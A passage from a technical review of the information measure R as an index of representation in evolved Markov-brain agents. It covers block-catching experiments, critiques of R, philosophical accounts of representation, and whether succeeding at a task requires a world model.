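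The agent has five sensors and no way to move. At the first step, the number of active sensors represents a number from 0 to 5. Which sensors are active doesn't matter, so a 2 can appear in ten different patterns. For the next three steps, each sensor is randomly on or off. A second number then appears, followed by three more steps of noise. Finally, all the sensors turn off, and the agent has to turn on its single output if the second number was larger than the first.

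An agent can't solve this by reflex, because its sensors are blank when it decides. It has to remember the first number, or something derived from it, through the noise until the second arrives, and then remember the result of the comparison through more noise.

Brains evolved for 20,000 generations without the bonus were right 97.39% of the time on average, and rewarding R added about half a percentage point. As in block-catching, Kirkpatrick stresses that performance rose earlier with the bonus. Rewarding R therefore helped on a second task, but the effect is small, and both tasks are of the same narrow kind, in which the agent must remember a few well-defined facts for a short time.

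### Unfamiliar blocks and faulty sensors

Faster evolution might have drawbacks. A brain rewarded for storing facts about one set of blocks could fit those blocks too closely or depend too much on accurate sensors. Kirkpatrick tested both possibilities.

For the first, populations evolved with one of four pairs of block sizes and then faced another pair. For example, brains that had evolved to catch blocks 2 units wide and avoid blocks 4 units wide had to catch blocks of 1 and avoid blocks of 5. The pair 3 and 5 was swapped with the pair 2 and 6 in the same way. The agents had a blind gap of either 2 or 3 units, which made eight conditions.

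Brains from populations with the bonus were significantly better in all eight conditions on the blocks they had evolved with. On the unfamiliar blocks, they were significantly better in three conditions and not significantly different in the other five, so there was no sign of the feared harm to generalisation. Kirkpatrick describes the gains as not large. Since these brains were also better at the original task, the gains may reflect greater general skill rather than a special ability to generalise.

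Kirkpatrick took brains that had evolved with perfect sensors and gave each sensor up to a 20% chance of showing a random value. The bonus for R made no consistent difference in this test. But when the noise was present during evolution, populations with the bonus produced significantly better brains, judged by their performance without noise. This experiment had 350 runs at each noise level.

Kirkpatrick offers two explanations. Noise makes a brain's score depend partly on luck, and R may give the algorithm a second indication of which brains are promising. Alternatively, rewarding R may favour agents that explore more, because they need more observations to build their knowledge, and the extra observations help compensate for bad ones. The first explanation is simpler, and it led to an experiment that supports it.

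### Fewer trials and the cost of calculating R

If R can compensate for an unreliable score, it should also help when the score comes from too few trials. Kirkpatrick evolved populations on a random subset of the 64 block-catching trials, drawing a new subset every generation, and tested the final brains on all 64. The subsets ranged from one trial to all 64, with 200 runs for each combination of size and method.

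The bonus helped Markov brains most when there were few trials. With 16 trials per generation, populations with the bonus ended up almost as good as ordinary populations with 32:

| Method | Trials per generation | Correct on all 64 | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolution | 32 | 93.1% | About 2,370 seconds |
| With the bonus for R | 16 | 92.4% | About 1,800 seconds |

For the same number of trials, rewarding R always took longer, because the program had to record the state of every brain and calculate its entropies in every generation. Halving the trials more than offset this and cut the total time by about a quarter. The timings are approximate, since only 3,267 of the 4,800 runs across all conditions recorded a time. The saving should be greater where each trial takes longer to simulate, such as in a detailed physical world, provided that calculating R is still quick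 by comparison. It may not be for large networks, and Kirkpatrick warns that the size of deep learning systems could limit the use of R in training them.

The number of trials can fall only so far. With a single trial, R leaves out the block's size and direction, so the bonus rewards only knowledge of which side the block is on.

Because the subset changed every generation, each population eventually encountered all the trials. In a stricter version of the experiment, Kirkpatrick permanently withheld 16 trials and tested the final brains on those:

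| Trials withheld | Effect of rewarding R |
|---|---|
| 16 chosen at random | Better, most clearly with fewer than 20 trials per generation |
| Four neighbouring starting positions | Better, often by 5 points or more with fewer than 18 trials per generation |
| Four evenly spaced starting positions | No notable difference |
| Every trial with one combination of size and direction | No notable difference, and very poor scores with either method |

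If the trials missing in the last row were those with small blocks moving left, the population had still met small blocks moving right and large blocks moving left. A brain that stored size and direction separately, and used size to decide whether to catch the block, might have handled the missing combination. These brains mostly didn't, even with a bonus for representing both facts.

A brain can have a high R and still fail in this way, because R counts any pattern of node values that distinguishes the cases in the log, including a separate pattern for each familiar combination. The brain's knowledge doesn't have to be organised in a way that lets it combine familiar features in new ways.

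### How much R is best?

The formula always rewards higher R. Kirkpatrick questioned whether more is always better while testing a similar reward for smearedness, the overlap of information across nodes and concepts. Rewarding either the highest or the lowest possible smearedness produced worse brains than ordinary evolution. Aiming for a particular value sometimes worked. In block-catching, targets of 4, 6 and 10 produced better brains than ordinary evolution, but a target of 8 did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each target had 100 runs and there is no obvious reason why 8 would do worse than both 6 and 10.

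A more systematic search used MAP-Elites, the method that sorts brains into bins and keeps the best one in each. Kirkpatrick made a grid with steps of 0.2 bits for R and 0.9 for smearedness. In each round, the program picked 10 brains at random from the grid and mutated them. Each mutant replaced the brain in the bin matching its R and smearedness if it performed better. Brains therefore competed only with others that stored a similar amount of information in a similarly spread-out way. After 200,000 rounds, the program had tested 2 million brains, the same number as a population of 100 evolving for 20,000 generations.

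Kirkpatrick had expected the best bins to have intermediate smearedness, and they did. Unexpectedly, they also had intermediate R, around 0.9 bits in block-catching and 1.1 bits in number comparison. The best block-catching bin averaged 99.66% correct, significantly better than R-augmentation. But in number comparison, the best bin averaged only 86.66%, far below the 97.39% that ordinary evolution achieved. Kirkpatrick suggests that the grid was too large for that task, since much of it stayed empty.

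If about 0.9 bits is enough for block-catching, the bonus sometimes favors unneeded information over better performance. Raising R from 0.9 to 2 bits multiplies fitness by 1.28, while correcting a mistake multiplies it by only 1.21. A brain with the extra information and one extra mistake would therefore have more offspring than a brain with neither. A formula that stopped rewarding R beyond some point might work better, although finding that point for a new task would take many more runs.

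Kirkpatrick speculates that too much representation could leave a network with more internal models than it can reconcile when it has to decide. The map doesn't establish this, because a bin with a very high R could have a low average even if knowing more isn't harmful. If mutations rarely produce such brains, the search would find them late and have little time to improve them, so the bin would contain few good ones.

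### What the experimenter supplies

Someone must decide what a brain should know before the bonus can be used, and this choice can reveal part of the answer. In block-catching, the block's size determines whether the agent should catch it. In number comparison, E includes which number is larger, which is what the agent has to report. Rewarding R therefore gives the genetic algorithm more information about the task than the score alone does, and some of the benefit may come from that extra information.

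Kirkpatrick gives an example that could separate the two effects. Suppose the blocks came in two colours that the sensors could detect but that had nothing to do with which blocks to catch. Rewarding knowledge of colour would encourage memory without pointing towards the solution. Kirkpatrick expects this reward would probably not help. If it did, the benefit would have to come from memory circuits being available for other uses, not from knowing the right facts. Kirkpatrick recommends testing such cases but did not run the experiment.

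With the right concepts, rewarding R makes it easier for evolution to find good block-catchers, at least among sparsely connected networks. But this result is about populations, not individual brains. A brain gets the same bonus for storing information even if the node that stores it has no influence on what the agent does.

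## What can R miss or miscount?

A hidden node that stores a block's direction can increase R by up to 1 bit even if no gate reads the node. Schossau and colleagues concede more generally that an agent may represent a threat without responding to it.

Marstaller and colleagues answer this sort of worry with the correlation between R and fitness, which they take as a sign that R reflects a functional purpose. The correlation makes it likely that many brains use some of what they store, but an experimenter has to interfere with a particular brain to find out which of its stored information is useful.

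### Forcing nodes on and off

The simplest interference is the knock-out test, which forces one node to 0 and then to 1. Marstaller and colleagues describe it only as a way to find inert nodes, and they don't compare the damage with each node's R. The two can disagree in both directions:

| Hidden node | R for direction | Effect of forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stores direction, and a motor gate depends on it | 1 bit | More mistakes |
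| Stores direction, but no gate reads it | 1 bit | None |
| One of three copies, read by a gate that follows the majority | 1 bit | None, unless a second copy is forced to the same value |
| Always on, and a motor gate needs it on | 0 bits | More mistakes at 0, none at 1 |

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) discusses both kinds of mismatch between the information a node carries and the effect of disrupting it. When several nodes store the same information, the network can often work without one of them, so an experimenter who sees no damage should try disrupting groups of nodes. Ten hidden nodes form 1,023 groups, counting single nodes. A node that never changes carries no information, but forcing it to a new value can still disrupt everything that reads it.

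Hintze and Adami propose a measure that includes use from the start. Relay information is the information that a set of hidden nodes shares with both the network's input and its output, given the state of the remaining hidden nodes:

I_R = I(X_in : X_out : Y_R | Y_0),

where Y_R is the chosen set and Y_0 the rest. Conditioning on Y_0 removes the contribution of idle nodes that merely copy the working ones.

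Relay information was tested on two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden nodes. One was trained in the ordinary way. The other was assembled from ten small networks, each trained on a single digit, so that the role of each node was known. Relay information accounted for at least 75% of the variation in knock-out damage in the assembled network, but only at least 45% in the ordinary one, where information was spread more widely. Unlike a block-catching agent, these networks have no memory and their outputs don't change what they see next, so the result doesn't carry over to Markov brains without further work.

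### The experimenter's list

R measures information only about the concepts that researchers choose to list. Suppose an agent's hidden nodes record which of four equally likely positions a block occupies, two to the agent's left and two to its right. The nodes hold 2 bits, but R counts only 1 if the list includes only the block's side. If the nodes instead recorded whether the block had started in an odd or an even column, R would be 0.

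The list can also include irrelevant features. If it included a block colour that had no bearing on the task, remembering that colour would still raise a brain's R. *Use and usability* gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Detailed information about the texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find food, but becomes useful if it wants to climb out. A stored fact's usefulness depends on the task, which does not appear in the formula for R.

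It may seem safer to list everything, since a simulated world permits it. But consider a deterministic brain that starts every trial in the same state. R can be written as

R = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S).

If E identifies the exact trial and step, it fixes the value of every internal node, so the second term is zero and R = H(M|S). R then includes all internal activity that the sensors don't account for, even a node that switches on and off at alternate steps. Because R can't separate representation from the brain's other activity when E lists every feature of the environment, the experimenter has to choose which features to include.

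Even with a good list, it can be unclear what a state represents. In the 2013 task, every small block should be caught, so a node that distinguishes small from large has the same R for "small" as for "should be caught". *Use and usability* describes a similar ambiguity in the visual cortex, where a cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one might represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or texture.

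The remedy is to separate features that normally coincide. Bohm and colleagues did so in their version of the task, where the right response to a medium block depended on its direction. They then measured how well sets of hidden nodes predicted each size, the direction, the correct response and several combinations. As a control, they included a block size that never occurred, which no node should predict. A claim that a node tracks one feature is more convincing if the node still tracks it once the features are separated.

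### Memory outside the brain

Some of the information an agent needs may be outside its brain. The agent with the simplest of Bohm and colleagues' three perfect brains ended each trial in a position that depended on the type of block. Small blocks, which it had to catch, came down in the blind gap between its sensors. Medium blocks moving right, which it also had to catch, came down over one inner sensor. Every block it had to avoid was out of view. The agent's position relative to the block therefore preserved much of its decision, but that position is part of the world, not part of M.

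Bohm and colleagues call this "offloading" and suggest it as one reason why brains that make no mistakes can hold so little information about the blocks. R is still calculated correctly in such a case, since its definition covers only internal states, but a low R doesn't mean that the agent has no access to the missing facts.

Moving the agent one column sideways late in a trial would help show whether it uses the world in this way. An agent that reads its decision back through its sensors should respond to the change. The simple brain probably wouldn't, because its sensors didn't influence its moves by then. The other two brains still used their sensors near the end, so they are better candidates for offloading.

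### When the action shapes the world

Mutual information is symmetric, so R can't distinguish a state that tracks the world from one that changed it. For example, an agent with blank sensors might sit beneath a stationary object. A hidden node, set at random, sends the agent left or right, which leaves the object on the opposite side. The node now carries 1 bit about which side the object is on, although no information about the object reached the brain.

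*Use and usability* notes that if carrying information were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that this symmetry would be a problem for an account based on information alone, and relies on further conditions to remove it.

This problem is smaller in the block-catching task, because the agent can't change a block's size or direction. It affects the side the block is on more, since that depends on where the agent has moved. Even for size and direction, a record of the agent's own movements can raise R, because combining it with the current sensor reading may reveal something about the block. That information could be quite useful to the agent, but it would be odd to say that the record by itself represented the block's direction.

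A node that correlates with a later state of the world may have caused that state or correctly predicted it, and the order of events can't show which. A cleaner test is to run a trial twice with the block moving in opposite directions, while making the agent repeat the same movements. If the node's values differ between runs, the block must have affected it.

Researchers also use a directed measure, transfer entropy. From X to Y it is

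I(X_t : Y_t+1 | Y_t),

the information that X's present state adds about Y's next state beyond what Y's own present state provides. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examined it on Markov brains evolved to detect motion and locate sounds. The measure has a direction but can miss real influences. If a node's next value is the XOR of two random inputs, the transfer entropy from each input is zero, although the node depends on both.

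### A step counter

Suppose the sensors are blank throughout a trial. In the first half, the block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. By the second half, the agent has always moved directly beneath the block, which the 2013 coding counts as "left". Suppose also that a hidden node is off during the first half and on during the second, whatever the block does. Its R for the block's side is still 0.31 bits, because the block always counts as "left" when the node is on.

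It would be misleading to count the node as a memory of the block, because the node carries information about how trials usually go but none about this trial. One could argue that this is still real knowledge, since someone with a watch in a windowless room knows something about the light outside.

The 2013 design partly prevents an agent from raising R just by counting steps. If an agent never moves, the 20 starting positions make every relative position equally common at every step, so counting steps adds nothing to R. With a skilled agent, the positions are no longer equally common, because it moves towards some blocks and away from others.

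An experimenter can measure how much of R comes from timing by shuffling the recordings. The hidden states are swapped between trials, but only between records from the same step with the same sensor pattern. This keeps any information a clock would provide and removes any link to the individual block. In the example, R would stay at 0.31 bits, which shows that the node is a clock. The experimenter can instead condition on the step number T as well and calculate I(E:M|S,T), which is zero for any pure step counter.

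Shuffling across all steps instead estimates how much R would arise by chance in a small recording. Marstaller and colleagues compared evolved brains with random ones but reported neither kind of shuffle.

### States that are always wrong

Marstaller and colleagues say representations can be wrong, but a hidden node that always shows the opposite of a block's direction has the same R as an accurate node.

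R's insensitivity to inversion can reasonably be defended, because "on" has no fixed meaning in a Markov brain. If every gate that reads the node treats "off" as "moving right", the inversion is just another code. An error arises only when the gates that read the node use a different code from the gate that writes to it. For example, if a mutation reverses the writing gate but leaves the motor gates unchanged, the agent moves the wrong way while the node's R stays the same.

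*Use and usability* makes the same point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The person reaches left for things that are on the right, although their visual system carries as much information as before. Yetman adds that the fault may lie in how a system uses a representation, as when someone reliably gets lost because they are holding an accurate map the wrong way round.

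Manually inverting the node at every step would reveal the mismatch, because the agent's performance would recover. It would not show which gate caused the mismatch, the one that writes to the node or the one that reads from it. The line of descent might show this, since it records which gate mutated.

R also hides occasional errors inside an average. The contribution of a single moment is

log₂ [p(e|m,s) / p(e|s)],

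which is positive if the internal state makes the true state of the world seem more likely, and negative if it makes it seem less likely. Take blank sensors and a memory that is right 90% of the time. Each correct moment contributes 0.85 bits and each wrong one −2.32 bits, and their weighted average is the familiar 0.53 bits. These values can locate errors, but only relative to what the node usually indicates. A node that is always inverted contributes +1 bit every time.

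### Separating unique from joint information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, is meant to split R into the information that only the internal states carry and the synergy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that the method needs an added definition of unique, redundant or synergistic information, based on a choice of axioms. One axiom for redundancy is that adding another source must never increase the information that all the sources share.

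The choice of definition can change how R is split between unique information and synergy. Suppose the sensors show only a block's size and a hidden node stores only its direction, with all four combinations equally likely. R is 1 bit, which seems obviously unique to the node, but Williams and Beer's original measure counts it all as synergy. For each combination, the measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the sensors and the node provide, then averages the results. Both always provide 1 bit, so the measure finds 1 bit of redundancy, even though size and direction are independent, and this leaves no unique information.

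*Shared Information* (2012) found another oddity in this measure: the amount two sources share can shrink when the target includes more. Theorists have since proposed many replacements, whose properties *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews at length. Larger brains also pose a practical problem, because the number of synergy terms grows super-exponentially with the number of sources, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026).

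Bohm and colleagues rejected the approach for Markov brains because it depends on specific information, which isn't additive. They instead used "fragmentation", the size of the smallest set of nodes that predicts a feature to a chosen accuracy. One of their tasks required brains to repeat bits they had received 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier, and 100 of 250 runs produced a perfect brain. In one of these brains, two hidden nodes each gave no information about a required output, but together determined it. The brain delayed a bit in a roundabout way, by combining it with the next bit using XOR and undoing the operation a step later.

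Fragmentation can therefore find information that a node-by-node table of R would miss. However, it doesn't divide R into unique and joint parts, and it doesn't show whether the brain uses the information it finds. In Bohm and colleagues' most complex block-catching brain, two different sets of nodes predicted the next value of the same hidden node, and even the wiring didn't show which set was responsible.

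### Scrambling what the agent knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, scramble some of the correlations between a system and its environment and test whether the system maintains itself as well as before. They define semantic, or meaningful, information as the smallest amount of correlation that can remain without reducing the system's ability to maintain itself.

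Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many survive the year, so a rock's correlation with its field has little value to it. Hurricanes do about as well over an hour if moved to another patch of warm ocean. But if someone moves birds that have hidden food to random places, their memories of the hiding places no longer match the forest, and more of them die. The value of information can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

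This would exclude the useless colour. If a brain stores 1 bit about size and 1 bit about colour, and scrambling the colour doesn't worsen its performance, only 1 of its 2 bits is semantic.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't apply their theory to Markov brains, and it would be an awkward fit. A block-catching agent doesn't maintain itself, since a missed block does it no harm during the trial. They prefer to measure viability by low entropy in the system's states, and a brain with no gates would score perfectly because its hidden nodes never leave 0. One could measure viability by the number of correct catches instead, but they object to goals that a scientist assigns from outside, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist and not to the system.

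Kolchinsky and Wolpert also discuss an evolutionary alternative called teleosemantics. It holds that a frog's response to a small black spot refers to flies because such spots went with flies in the past and eating flies helped frogs survive. They reject it for their own purposes because it depends on a system's history and excludes things that never evolved. Neither point is much of a drawback for Markov brains, which evolved and whose ancestry is recorded.

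Whatever one decides about meaning, the scrambling would be a useful test of whether an agent uses the information that R measures. An experimenter could pause many trials, swap the complete hidden states between trials with the same sensor pattern, and let them continue. The swap would remove exactly the correlation that R measures, while keeping every hidden pattern as common as before. It would also avoid two of the problems with knock-outs, because a node that is always on would keep its value and a set of redundant copies would move together. If performance didn't fall, the agent was not using that information at the moment of the swap. None of the studies of R by Marstaller, Schossau or Kirkpatrick and their colleagues reports such a test.

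### What philosophers ask for

Most philosophers think a representation must do more than correlate with what it represents. *Use and usability* sorts accounts of representation into three levels, which define representations as states that carry information, states that are useful or usable, and states that the system actually uses. It doesn't rank the levels, because different research projects need different notions of representation. R belongs mainly to the first level, although a well-chosen list of concepts moves it towards the second.

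On Yetman's stricter account, an internal state represents a feature if (1) it carries information about the feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map that can only be used to mop up spilled milk fails the second condition. The fourth rules out incidental content, such as what the map's ink reveals about the factory that printed it. Yetman claims only that the four conditions together are sufficient, so a state that fails one might still be a representation.

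A positive R doesn't guarantee even the first condition on Yetman's list, mutual information between the internal state and the environment. In the XOR case, R is 1 bit, but the internal state alone carries no information about the environment. A positive R does guarantee that the internal state adds information about the environment beyond the current sensor reading, a condition that Yetman's list leaves out.

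Whether information is usable depends on the mechanism that reads it as well as on the brain's state. Neuroscientists often count information as usable if a weighted sum of the activity can extract it. Two nodes that encode a fact as their XOR fail that standard, but a single Markov gate can read them in one step. However, a fact spread over five nodes takes more than one gate, because no gate has more than four inputs.

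| Requirement | Does a positive R establish it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the current sensors | Yes | Nothing more, if the recording is complete |
| Information in the internal states alone | Not always | A positive I(E:M) |
| Relevance to the agent's task | No | Scrambling one concept and testing performance |
| A usable format | No | Checking which gates could extract the information |
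| A causal role in behaviour | No | Wiring, knock-outs and swapped hidden states |
| Robust behaviour | No | Trials with noise or unfamiliar blocks |

Some of the added evidence already exists for Markov brains. The wiring and logical rules of the perfect 2013 brain show that a node can hold a past signal and steer the agent, and Kirkpatrick tested evolved brains with noisy sensors and unfamiliar blocks. But these results come from different brains in different experiments, and a strong case would need all the evidence for the same state in the same brain.

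### Beer's alternative

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the concept of representation explains anything. On the dynamical view associated with Randall Beer, an agent's brain, body and surroundings form one coupled system, and we explain the agent's behaviour by describing how that system changes over time. As Marstaller and colleagues describe it, the network in Beer's original version of the task settles into a different attractor for each category. An attractor is a pattern of activity that the network tends to stay in once it gets there, and it can directly drive the decision to stay or move away, without any memory of earlier readings.

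Marstaller and colleagues reply that their task is different because the agent must compare readings from at least two moments. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. A latch such as node 6 in their perfect brain is a small dynamical system with two stable states, and the brain's eight logical rules describe everything it does without reference to blocks.

R can't be used to choose between the two descriptions, because an attractor that persists after an object has left the sensors would also have a positive R. The two descriptions can also be used together. Beer, who helped to invent partial information decomposition, published an analysis with Williams in 2015 that covered both information processing and dynamics in simple agents.

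Yetman accepts that feedback between perception and action can explain some behaviour without representations, but argues that robust behaviour justifies including representations in the explanation. For example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. A purely physical explanation would differ for each route, while one based on the squirrel's goal and its sense of place covers them all.

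This suggests testing Markov brains by flipping a node that seems to store a block's direction in the middle of a trial. If the agent then behaves as though the block were moving the other way, across many positions and both block sizes, the claim that the node represents direction predicts all these cases at once. The logical rules would predict them too, but only one at a time. If flipping the node instead caused a different, unrelated error in each case, its R would be just as high, but the dynamical description would explain the behavior better.

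## Does success at a task require an internal model of the world?

If two situations produce the same sensor reading but call for different actions, a reactive agent must fail in at least one of them, because it does the same thing in both. The 2013 block-catching task contains such pairs. Suppose the agent covers columns 0 to 5, the block is drifting right, one move remains, and only the sensor at the agent's right-hand edge is on. The block could be a small one in columns 5 and 6 or a large one in columns 5 to 8:

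| Block | Columns at landing | Agent stands still (columns 0–5) | Agent moves right (columns 1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6–7 | Misses it (wrong) | Catches it (right) |
| Large | 6–9 | Avoids it (right) | Catches it (wrong) |

Moving left has the same results as standing still. If the two blocks are equally likely, an agent that moves right with probability q succeeds with probability q for the small block and 1 − q for the large one, so its average success rate is 50% for any q. An agent that has stored the block's size can get both right.

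This argument also puts a minimum on R. The agent's move depends only on its sensors and internal states, so anything the move reveals about the block's size beyond the sensor reading must come from the internal states. In this situation, those states must carry 1 bit about size for the agent to be right every time, and at least 0.53 bits for it to be right 90% of the time. But R is an average over all time steps. If the ambiguous reading came up at one step in ten and the agent needed no memory at the others, perfect performance would guarantee only that R is at least 0.1 bits.

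The argument assumes that the agent actually gets into both situations, which an agent that can move may be able to avoid.

### Moving to a better view

Nolfi's *Power and limits of reactive agents* (2002) showed that agents without internal state can solve fairly complex tasks, because their actions partly determine what they sense next. In one strategy Nolfi describes, agents seek out unambiguous sensor patterns and avoid ambiguous ones.

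A reactive agent could succeed in the block-catching world if the blocks fell straight down, as they did in Beer's original task. Suppose it stands still when a single inner sensor is the only one active, and otherwise moves right. It starts with an ambiguous reading, in which only the right-hand edge sensor is on. After two moves, a small block is above a single inner sensor, so the agent stops and catches it. A large block never activates a single inner sensor alone, so the agent keeps going and has passed completely under the block after nine moves. The rule gives the right result for both blocks whenever 9 to 19 moves remain. The ambiguity of the first reading does no harm because moving right suits both blocks.

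This rule fails when blocks drift sideways. A block drifting right keeps pace with an agent moving right, so the sensor reading never changes and the agent catches both sizes. Marstaller and colleagues state that their version of the task requires memory, but they do not show the data behind the claim. The claim can be proved without data, at least for perfect performance.

When no sensor is active, a deterministic reactive agent always makes the same move. That move can match the drift of blocks going left or of blocks going right, but not both. In at least one direction, then, an unseen large block keeps shifting relative to the agent, by one or two columns per step. It can't pass the agent without overlapping it, because the two overlap in nine neighbouring positions. So the block either stays above the agent or keeps returning, and in both cases its relative position settles into a repeating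 cycle that includes at least one overlap. The trials include all 20 starting positions, and therefore every point on the cycle. Blocks that start at different points on the cycle are still at different points when they land, so together they occupy all of it. At least one of them must therefore land on the agent, which was supposed to avoid it.

Acting at random doesn't help, because a perfect score would then require every possible sequence of moves to succeed, including those in which the agent happens to follow a fixed rule.

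The proof shows that a perfect agent needs some internal state, but not that it must remember the block's direction. An agent that counted steps could change its rule partway through the fall, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also doesn't give the best score a reactive agent can reach. With eight sensor patterns and three possible moves, there are only 6,561 deterministic reactive rules, so an experimenter could find that score by testing them all.

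van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, took Nolfi's finding as the starting point for a comparison of reactive and non-reactive agents on active categorical perception. They define perceptual ambiguity as identical sensory states that require different responses. Whether such ambiguity forces an agent to use memory depends on what the agent can do about it, including how much time it has.

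*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with no time limit. Two states look identical, and the agent has to take one action in the first and another in the second to reach its goal. A memoryless agent that always responds in the same way never reaches the goal, but one that picks its actions at random eventually does with probability 1. A falling block sets a deadline, which makes random choice unreliable.

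Some agents also fall between reacting and representing. Nolfi discusses agents whose internal states record only their own earlier actions, which can indirectly carry information about their surroundings.

### Four tasks that need different amounts of memory

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, varied how much memory a block-catching task required. Their agents were three units wide, with two sensors separated by a one-unit gap, and had at most four hidden nodes. Only blocks at least three units wide could activate both sensors at once. The blocks drifted left or right as they fell, so every task required memory to work out direction. Albantakis and colleagues evolved 50 populations on each of four tasks for 60,000 generations:

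| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Additional demand on memory | Average final score | Best score with one hidden node | Average correlation between Φ and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None, since both sensors firing reveals a large block | 94% | 92.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | Size also requires more than one reading | 94% | 75.0% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Size also requires more than one reading | 83% | 78.1% | 0.27 |
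| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | At least three time steps must be combined | 80% | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The correlations compare integrated information, Φ, with performance along each line of descent.

The first two tasks give the cleanest comparison. Both have one size to catch and one to avoid, and average performance ended up the same, but a single reading can sometimes distinguish the sizes in the easier task and never in the harder one. Evolution produced brains with higher Φ in the harder task. Among the agents with perfect scores, 16 of 22 had integrated brains in that task, compared with 6 of 13 in the easier one.

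In the task that required the most memory, no brain without integration scored above 89.8%, and all eight lines that passed 90% had integrated brains. Average scores were lower on this task, which could confound comparisons between tasks. Albantakis and colleagues therefore also looked at the seven best lines, whose scores matched those on the easiest task, and found that their Φ was even higher.

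The limit of four hidden nodes probably contributed to this result. A small network without feedback between nodes can combine information from only a few time steps, so a larger one might have succeeded with less integration. The agent's body also matters. When Albantakis and colleagues restricted the agents' sensors or motors but kept the same falling blocks, more integrated brains evolved.

These results support the idea that selection favours memory when the environment demands more information than the senses provide. Albantakis and colleagues did not calculate R, so the results are not evidence about it, and R can be positive even when Φ is zero. All seven brains that performed the easiest task perfectly without integration had two hidden nodes that each fed back only into themselves, which is enough for memory.

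### Records, dynamics and wiring

A memory of where a block is going is not yet a model of the world. The term "world model" is itself loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and one can even regard a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, as implicitly containing a model. For interpreting R, it helps to separate what an agent knows about the present state of its world from what it knows about how that world works:

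| What the agent knows | Block-catching example | Does this knowledge raise R? |
|---|---|---|
| The current hidden state | This block is drifting right | Yes |
| How the world changes | Blocks keep drifting the same way | Only through better records of the current state |
| Which world it is in | Small blocks are the ones to catch | No, if this is the same in every trial |

A latch can store a block's direction even if nothing in the brain predicts where the block will land. Conversely, evolution can build facts about the world into a brain's wiring and truth tables before any trial begins. Because the wiring stays the same throughout a recording, it has zero entropy and cannot share information with anything in the log, so R does not detect it.

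The gap between performance and R is widest when an agent's sensors identify the state of the environment exactly. H(E|S) is then zero, so R is zero no matter what the agent stores or how well it performs.

Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be on. At each step it sees whether the lamp is on or off and presses button A or button B. Each button has a fixed chance of leaving the lamp on, which depends on whether the lamp is already on. The best agent needs no memory. It only has to press the better button for each state of the lamp, so there are four possible policies. An observer who knows nothing about the buttons, and considers all four policies equally likely to be best, learns 2 bits about this world by finding out which one is optimal, even though the agent's R is 0.

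Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved a general version of this. In a fully observed world with n states and m actions, a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for almost any reward that depends on the state, whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed period, averages it over time, or gives less weight to later rewards.

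In their proof, Harwood and colleagues represent complete ignorance of the environment by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. An agent with a choice of m actions in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions in each state where they differ turns a world where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy thus narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

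With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. That is a lot for an agent with an R of zero, but little compared with a full description of the world, which would take 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The policy shows which action is best in each state but leaves most other facts about the world undetermined.

R also averages over moments within one world, while n log m averages over possible worlds. The observer gains the n log m bits only by knowing that the policy is optimal. The result does not specify how the agent stores the information, and a lookup table with one action per state would be enough.

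### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known argument that success requires a model comes from a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome as predictable as possible, measured by low entropy. Their theorem, as stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), is that the simplest optimal regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, each state of the system corresponds to one of the regulator's actions, though several states may share an action.

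For example, a regulator might keep a room at 20 degrees by running a heater in cold weather, a fan in hot weather and nothing in mild weather. The mapping from weather to action is its "model". If the room had two equally good heaters, a regulator that chose between them at random would work just as well, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the original paper's title is too strong, because the proof applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

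A more serious objection is that the "model" can be empty. If the room were in a deep cave where the temperature was always 20 degrees, the best regulator would do nothing, and this constant policy would satisfy the theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby showed only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which they don't consider meaningful evidence of a model.

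The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so the regulator needs no memory and can have an R of zero. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings.

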